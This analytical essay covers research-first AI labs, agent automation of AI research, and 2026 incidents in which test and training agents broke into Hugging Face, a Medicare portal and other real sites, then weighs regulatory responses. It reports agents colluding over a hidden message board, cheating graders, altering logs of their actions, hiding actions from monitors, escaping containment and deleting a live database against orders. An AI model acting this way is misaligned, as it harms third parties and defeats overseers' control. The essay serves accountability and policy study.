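Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs in Paris, and the company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He thinks language models are a dead end and wants machines to plan with world models that predict an abstract description of the future instead of every pixel or word. The closest published result to this is V-JEPA 2, which his former group at Meta released in June 2025. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To reach a goal, the system predicted the results of many possible movements, chose the one whose result was closest to a picture of the goal, moved, and planned again. It could pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, but people did the long-range planning for those tasks by supplying pictures of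 the intermediate stages.

These five companies show that investors will fund research without a product, at least for a while. None has yet shown a system that rivals commercial agents on long tasks. They still depend on the commercial industry. Ineffable, for example, will train its superlearners on chips rented from Google Cloud (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*).

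### Agents that help build their successors

Researchers at the large companies use the same kinds of agent that customers buy, and OpenAI's researchers use Codex. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46%, but the significance of that rise depends on how OpenAI measured it. For the company's September report, an AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions, estimated how long a person would have needed and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. According to Naam, the November report used an updated method.

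This record of ordinary work is more realistic than a benchmark but has no fixed set of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could raise the overall success rate considerably even if the agents had not improved. With an equal mix of monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code for the systems that serve models (25%), the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the mix, the rate would be about 66%. The overall rate could also understate improvement if researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents.

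The broader categories show a similar pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The rate falls to 29% for building environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents are also unreliable on longer tasks. Naam calculates that they reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

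Even so, researchers find the agents useful. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's usage would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 respondents said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer's help and a model from 2024. When OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas in its recent models had come from, they credited people with all of the ideas in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some who worked on pre-training described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said his main idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

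Anthropic's own R&D Automation Index estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. It used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs an outside check. But according to Infobae, Anthropic staff told METR in interviews that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

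Individual estimates can make the effect look much bigger than it is. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR considered very weak evidence. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. These figures can be reconciled if only some of the work sped up. For example, if half the work became 12 times faster and the other half stayed the same, the whole would go about 1.8 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this kind of bottleneck at Anthropic, where human code review has become the constraint.

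METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. The redacted evidence might help settle this disagreement. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them partly on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive.

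The best evidence that agents can't yet replace researchers comes from a test at Princeton. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how the team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When their own reviews found faults, they added caveats instead of trying another approach. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Models have done much better on work whose results can be checked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models rerun the code behind published papers and confirm the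 results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test 15 months later.

Agents can therefore do a growing share of the work in AI research, while people still choose most of what to study. Even this partial automation undermines any separation between product development and research at the large developers. For example, when Anthropic makes Claude better at fixing customers' code, it also improves a tool for building the next Claude.

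### Where the computing power goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between research and development and serving users. Research had a larger share in 2024, when most research computing went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. A company can therefore have a billion users and still use about half its computing power for research.

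If OpenAI still used half its computing power for research and development at the end of 2025, that half would have equaled about 870,000 H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, Ineffable could rent about 63,000 H100s for a year with its whole seed round. Sutskever argued in the 2025 interview that the gap between his company and its larger rivals is smaller than their funding suggests, because they spend so much on serving customers and on product work. That is a fair point about the half of OpenAI's computing power that serves users, but the other half is still very large. Research-first laboratories will eventually need revenue too, unless their methods are much more efficient.

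A separation between product development and research on planning is hard to check from outside. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on practice tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as running it for customers. An inspector who saw only the data centre might not be able to tell the two apart.

Companies can also move computing power quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its unreleased Astra model because of its possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, it cut the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59%, but assigned enough additional chips to other models to offset about 85% of the cut. The restriction may have made the work safer by moving it to less capable models, but it hardly reduced the total number of chips assigned. If a law limited "planning research" in the same way, companies would probably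 move chips to work the law didn't mention.

### What a law could use

Safe Superintelligence still differs in purpose from a company selling coding agents, but purpose is a weak basis for an exemption. The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Its recitals also suggest that the rules may not cover a model used only internally, unless the internal work is essential to a product or affects people's rights. Anthropic's unreleased models show how hard these exemptions are to apply. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of them, which finished training between July and October, drove the recent acceleration in the company's development. Helping to build the next commercial model might count as essential to a product, but a company could argue that it was research.

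A law could more easily attach duties to a specific activity, such as using AI agents to develop a more capable model, whatever its purpose. OpenAI already sorts its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, using a scheme that Epoch AI developed. A regulator could require similar figures from every large developer, with common definitions and an outside check on the classifier. OpenAI says such reporting should be compulsory. A regulator would learn more from a sharp rise in high-level planning by agents, which was still rare in September, than from another increase in lines of code.

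Release is the clearest dividing line, because anyone can establish when a company began to sell a model. It suits duties that customers rely on, such as instructions, warnings and incident support. But if every safety duty began at release, some would begin too late. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, Anthropic has set a threshold at which its AI would speed up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development. That threshold depends on what happens inside the company, so a model could help cross it without ever going on sale.

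The training signal is the distinction most relevant to Cohen's argument. A regulator could ask how long the practice tasks are, where the reward comes from, and whether the model keeps learning after it has passed its safety tests, without having to decide whether the model "really" plans. But enforcing the rule would require powers of inspection, and a company could still describe one long task as several short ones.

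Continued learning deserves particular attention because Silver, Sutton and Tworek all want it. Today's commercial models mostly keep the same weights between releases, so a test result stays relevant for some time. An agent that updates its weights every day could come to behave differently from the version that passed. A law could require developers to retest an agent after a set amount of further learning and to keep earlier versions they can restore. This rule would miss some changes, since an agent with fixed weights can also change its behaviour by storing notes. But a developer can read and delete notes much more easily than it can find out what a month of learning has done to a network.

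Existing thresholds could miss such a system. California's heavier duties depend on annual revenue, so they would not apply to a laboratory with nothing to sell. At the prices used earlier, Ineffable's seed round could pay for several training runs of 10^26 operations, but California's law covers only foundation models, which it defines partly as models trained on a broad data set. Lawyers could argue over whether an agent that learned from its own experience fits that description. If the research-first laboratories succeed, their agents would match the definition of a long-term planning agent much better than Codex or Claude Code does, but fewer of the current rules would cover them.

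## Where failures arose in 2026 and who could have prevented them

The best-documented agent failures of 2026 happened before the agents had any customers, while developers were training models or testing what they could do, usually with some safeguards switched off. The agents got into computers and websites whose owners were not involved in the work.

| Case | Stage | Who ran the agents | Who set up the environment | Who noticed first | Who told the victim | How long it took |
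|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Evaluation | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days from the start of the breach |
| Three organisations, from April | Evaluation | Anthropic | Irregular, a testing contractor | Anthropic, by 24 July | Anthropic, 27 July, though it reached only two | Up to about three months |
| A real website, in a test of OpenAI models | Evaluation | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | Unclear | Unclear |
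| Meta and Google models | Evaluation | Irregular | Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute tests, from 25 July | Evaluation | The institute | The institute | The institute, 28 July | Unclear; the institute told OpenAI on 3 August | 3 days to notice, 6 more to tell OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal, 19 June | Training | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI, 10 September | 83 days |
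| DSEwiki, a German programmers' wiki, by June | Unclear | OpenAI | OpenAI | The wiki's moderators | Outside researchers published the case on 4 September | About three months |

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models find and exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

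Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the agents had obtained the right answer by cheating before they attacked Hugging Face, but they believed the grader would also check how they had got it. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

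Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and on 20 July it told Hugging Face that those agents were probably responsible.

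Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, during training, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after agents had brought down a shared internal service, responders found that the agents had taken administrative control of it. They repaired the service and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

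OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company has tested it. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response, so the May warnings were out of scope. The three investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 long transcripts. They report that OpenAI was forthcoming and, except where they say otherwise, redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and say this affected some drafting decisions.

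The resulting account describes in detail what the agents did but gives much less explanation of why OpenAI let the tests continue. METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training. The Decoder says such investigations could take weeks or months.

### Tests by outside evaluators

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

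In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access. But Irregular's test machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

The three models behaved differently when they saw evidence that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation and published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped, but only after breaking in. Anthropic finds the order of these results somewhat encouraging but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. It blames the test setup more than the models' values, which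 seems fair for most of the runs but less so for the four in which Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real.

A similar incident occurred during Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI (2026), a model broke into a real website that had the same name as a made-up target. Meta and Google models were also involved in incidents during Irregular's tests, but these are poorly documented. In its post, OpenAI mentions only that Irregular had told it about related cases involving other laboratories.

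The UK AI Security Institute's case was different because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It listed the networks they could attack but didn't tell them how they could use the internet. Its staff later counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. In those two, the agent used outside accounts and services without permission, but there is no evidence that either attempt worked. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of spotting it.

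These tests began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests. Anthropic didn't publish its findings until 30 July, but the OpenAI announcement alone was a good reason to watch the agents more closely.

### The Medicare portal and the wiki

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends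 oversight of AI companies*, the breach happened during training.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff found the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

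The wiki case became public after researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

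The site's moderators had begun deleting the posts in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down. The visits are only circumstantial evidence, but if the researchers are right, OpenAI knew about this kind of behaviour well before it told anyone. Other researchers traced the agents to 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher, according to a second Fortune report (2026).

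By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The public knows the details of only a few of those cases, and many may be as minor as unwanted edits.

### What stopped and what restarted

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. It later paused reinforcement learning for products for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That run went ahead on 28 August. OpenAI as a whole slowed down less than these pauses suggest, because it moved most of the freed chips to other models during August.

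The second pause came in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they used.

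The evidence for those fixes still comes largely from OpenAI. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

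Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

Anthropic also paused some of its training, halting its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It described the pause in a post on 31 August and promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on contractors. Kahn (2026) reported the pause the next day in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*. Anthropic has since released new flagship models, so the pause didn't delay it for long.

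Irregular suspended the affected tests and began writing guidance on containing agents. OpenAI said it would review how it and outside evaluators agree on internet access, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test. These changes are sensible, but no outside body has reported whether the companies carried them out.

### The inquiries

Australia has gone furthest. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare case, but it published only the recommendations, not the findings behind them. One recommendation is to "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that could test models and impose penalties, and is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from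 causing harm. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Legislation is due in 2027, so none of this is binding yet. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences.

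A separate parliamentary inquiry sent the prime minister its early advice on 12 October, recommending independent experts inside the leading AI companies and early access for security agencies to new models trained in Australia. At a hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and supported a reporting requirement, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Anthropic also supported one. Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The inquiry planned to finish its final report at the end of November.

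Members of Congress have had less success. Casar (2026), a Democratic House member from Texas, asked OpenAI for the agents' logs in August and called the company's reply insufficient because it left them out. On 9 September, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, asked for a list by 24 September of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. Neither man can compel an answer on his own, but the Federal Trade Commission can. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The commission doesn't appear to have announced any result.

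### Would rules for frontier developers have helped?

A law that applies when a company sells a model would have missed all of these cases. Rules covering the whole company would have reached most of them, and probably helped most in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could have stopped the tests in May, June or early July, but the people with the authority to do so lacked some of the information. A supervisor like those that oversee banks could require companies to report every containment failure to one person with the power to halt a run. If the July responders had known about the May sightings, they would have had a much stronger reason to keep the tests off.

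California's SB 53 doesn't go that far, and the harm at Hugging Face was far below its threshold for a catastrophe. The law does count one kind of incident even if no one is injured. This is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The ExploitGym agents researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A lawyer could argue that this qualifies, but the report would go to the state, not to Hugging Face.

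Reporting deadlines would have made less difference than the Australian debate suggests. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of tracing the agents, and Anthropic took three days, so a law requiring developers to warn victims within 72 hours of discovering an intrusion would not have changed either case. In the Medicare case, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September. But the agent had broken in 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, and a deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened that delay.

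Anthropic's review shows the same problem. The first intrusion went unnoticed for about three months, yet once the company looked, it found all three incidents in about a day. A deadline alone gives a company no reason to look and may discourage it from looking. Developers would also need a duty to monitor their own runs, and someone outside the company would need to check that they do. An embedded evaluator could do that if the company couldn't restrict which dates the evaluator reviewed.

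### Would controls on planning agents have helped?

Cohen and colleagues' ban would have helped only if it had covered the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, which is doubtful. That model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, so a compute limit low enough to block the research model might well have blocked Sol too. The ban also targets agents that plan for a distant goal, whereas developers had trained this model on tasks that end.

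The agents behaved a little like the ones Cohen warns about, since they put enormous effort into influencing their own scores. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training had reinforced them. A regulator with access to the training signal might have seen this months before the attack. But these agents were trying to pass a test, and the evidence doesn't show any of them seeking power beyond what the test seemed to require. METR reports that the attack wound down after many of their runs ended.

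Osogami's limit on consecutive actions looks more useful, especially for the UK institute's tests. The institute's staff knew the agents were online, so a required check after a set number of outside actions could have brought someone in before the third day. The limit would have failed in the Irregular cases because it counts only actions that affect the outside world, and Anthropic believed that nothing Claude did could leave the simulation. At OpenAI, the limit would have had to count the actions of all 1,200 agents together, and the company didn't know they were cooperating.

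In the Medicare case, a person who saw the agent's failed attempt on the first health agency might have stopped it before the second. But there are too many runs for people to review them all. Spending one minute on each of a billion runs would take more than 8,000 years of full-time labour, so software has to choose which runs a person sees.

OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked what Claude did. Both companies had switched these safeguards off to measure what the models could do, which makes sense for a filter that refuses requests. But a monitor that only alerts a person would interfere little with the measurement, and a rule could require one whenever the other safeguards are off. METR's October findings suggest that agents may learn to avoid a monitor too.

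### Would shared responsibility have helped?

Shared duties would have done the most good in the contractor cases. Checking whether Irregular's machines could reach the internet would have prevented incidents for several developers. Irregular could probably have prevented them with the least effort, though each of its customers could have run the same check. Based on Anthropic's account, each side seems to have relied on the other. If the contractor had been required to certify that a test was isolated, and the developer to verify it before the first run, either could have caught the mistake.

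The EU's AI Act doesn't fit this arrangement well, since a contractor that only tests models is neither a provider nor a deployer in the ordinary sense. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That attitude is good for repairing its own process, but it doesn't protect the contractor's other customers.

In the British tests, the institute controlled the network, the instructions and the monitoring. OpenAI's main decision was to supply a model without its cyber filters. A rule for developers alone would not have covered the institute, a government body that was best placed to prevent the problem.

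Several parties had some control over the failure at Hugging Face. ExploitGym included tasks that turned out to be impossible, and both a supplier's software and Hugging Face's own systems had unknown flaws. OpenAI had the easiest options. It could have given agents an acceptable way to give up on a task, which would have removed much of the pressure while keeping the hard tasks that a later model might solve. It could also have left the tests off after 5 July.

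Services Australia could have fixed its portal and read its inbox sooner, but it had no contract with OpenAI and could not have known that an agent was coming. It would almost certainly cost less for a developer to prevent harm from its training runs than for more than 100 organisations to each protect themselves. For people outside the supply chain, sharing responsibility only affects whether they can recover their losses afterwards, and Services Australia had few obvious losses to claim.

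### Failures of agents in use

These cases may give a distorted picture because laboratories keep detailed records of their agents and have recently begun to search them. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review. An ordinary company that uses an agent may keep few logs, have nobody to read them, and settle any trouble privately. After Anthropic's post, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern. Later cases add substantial evidence, but most come from one company.

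Well-documented failures of agents that customers were using are much scarcer, and two of the clearest date from 2025. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to change nothing. He noticed quickly because the data was his own. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones. Replit, as the agent's builder, could easily have prevented the deletion, and rules for frontier developers would have done little to stop it.

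The other case was deliberate misuse. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had got into a few. Anthropic detected the campaign through its monitoring, shut down the accounts and warned victims. The developer was again best placed to act, but only because the model was closed and the company was monitoring its use.

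Testers have also found weaknesses that attackers might have used. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which was already on sale. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, combined with hidden instructions to the agent, the flaws allowed an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an outsider impersonate the user on other websites. Because this was a demonstration rather than an incident, it shows that released agents can fail seriously, but not how often they do.

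Dramatic failures are probably less common in commercial use, because released models normally run with their safeguards on and few customers ask an agent to attack anything. But customers give agents access to payments, records and live systems, so ordinary mistakes can still be expensive. The shortage of reports from deployers is weak evidence that they have fewer problems. Much of the Australian inquiry's advice on reporting is for developers that deploy models and agents in Australia. A reporting rule that also covered the businesses using those agents would start to produce figures on failures in commercial use.
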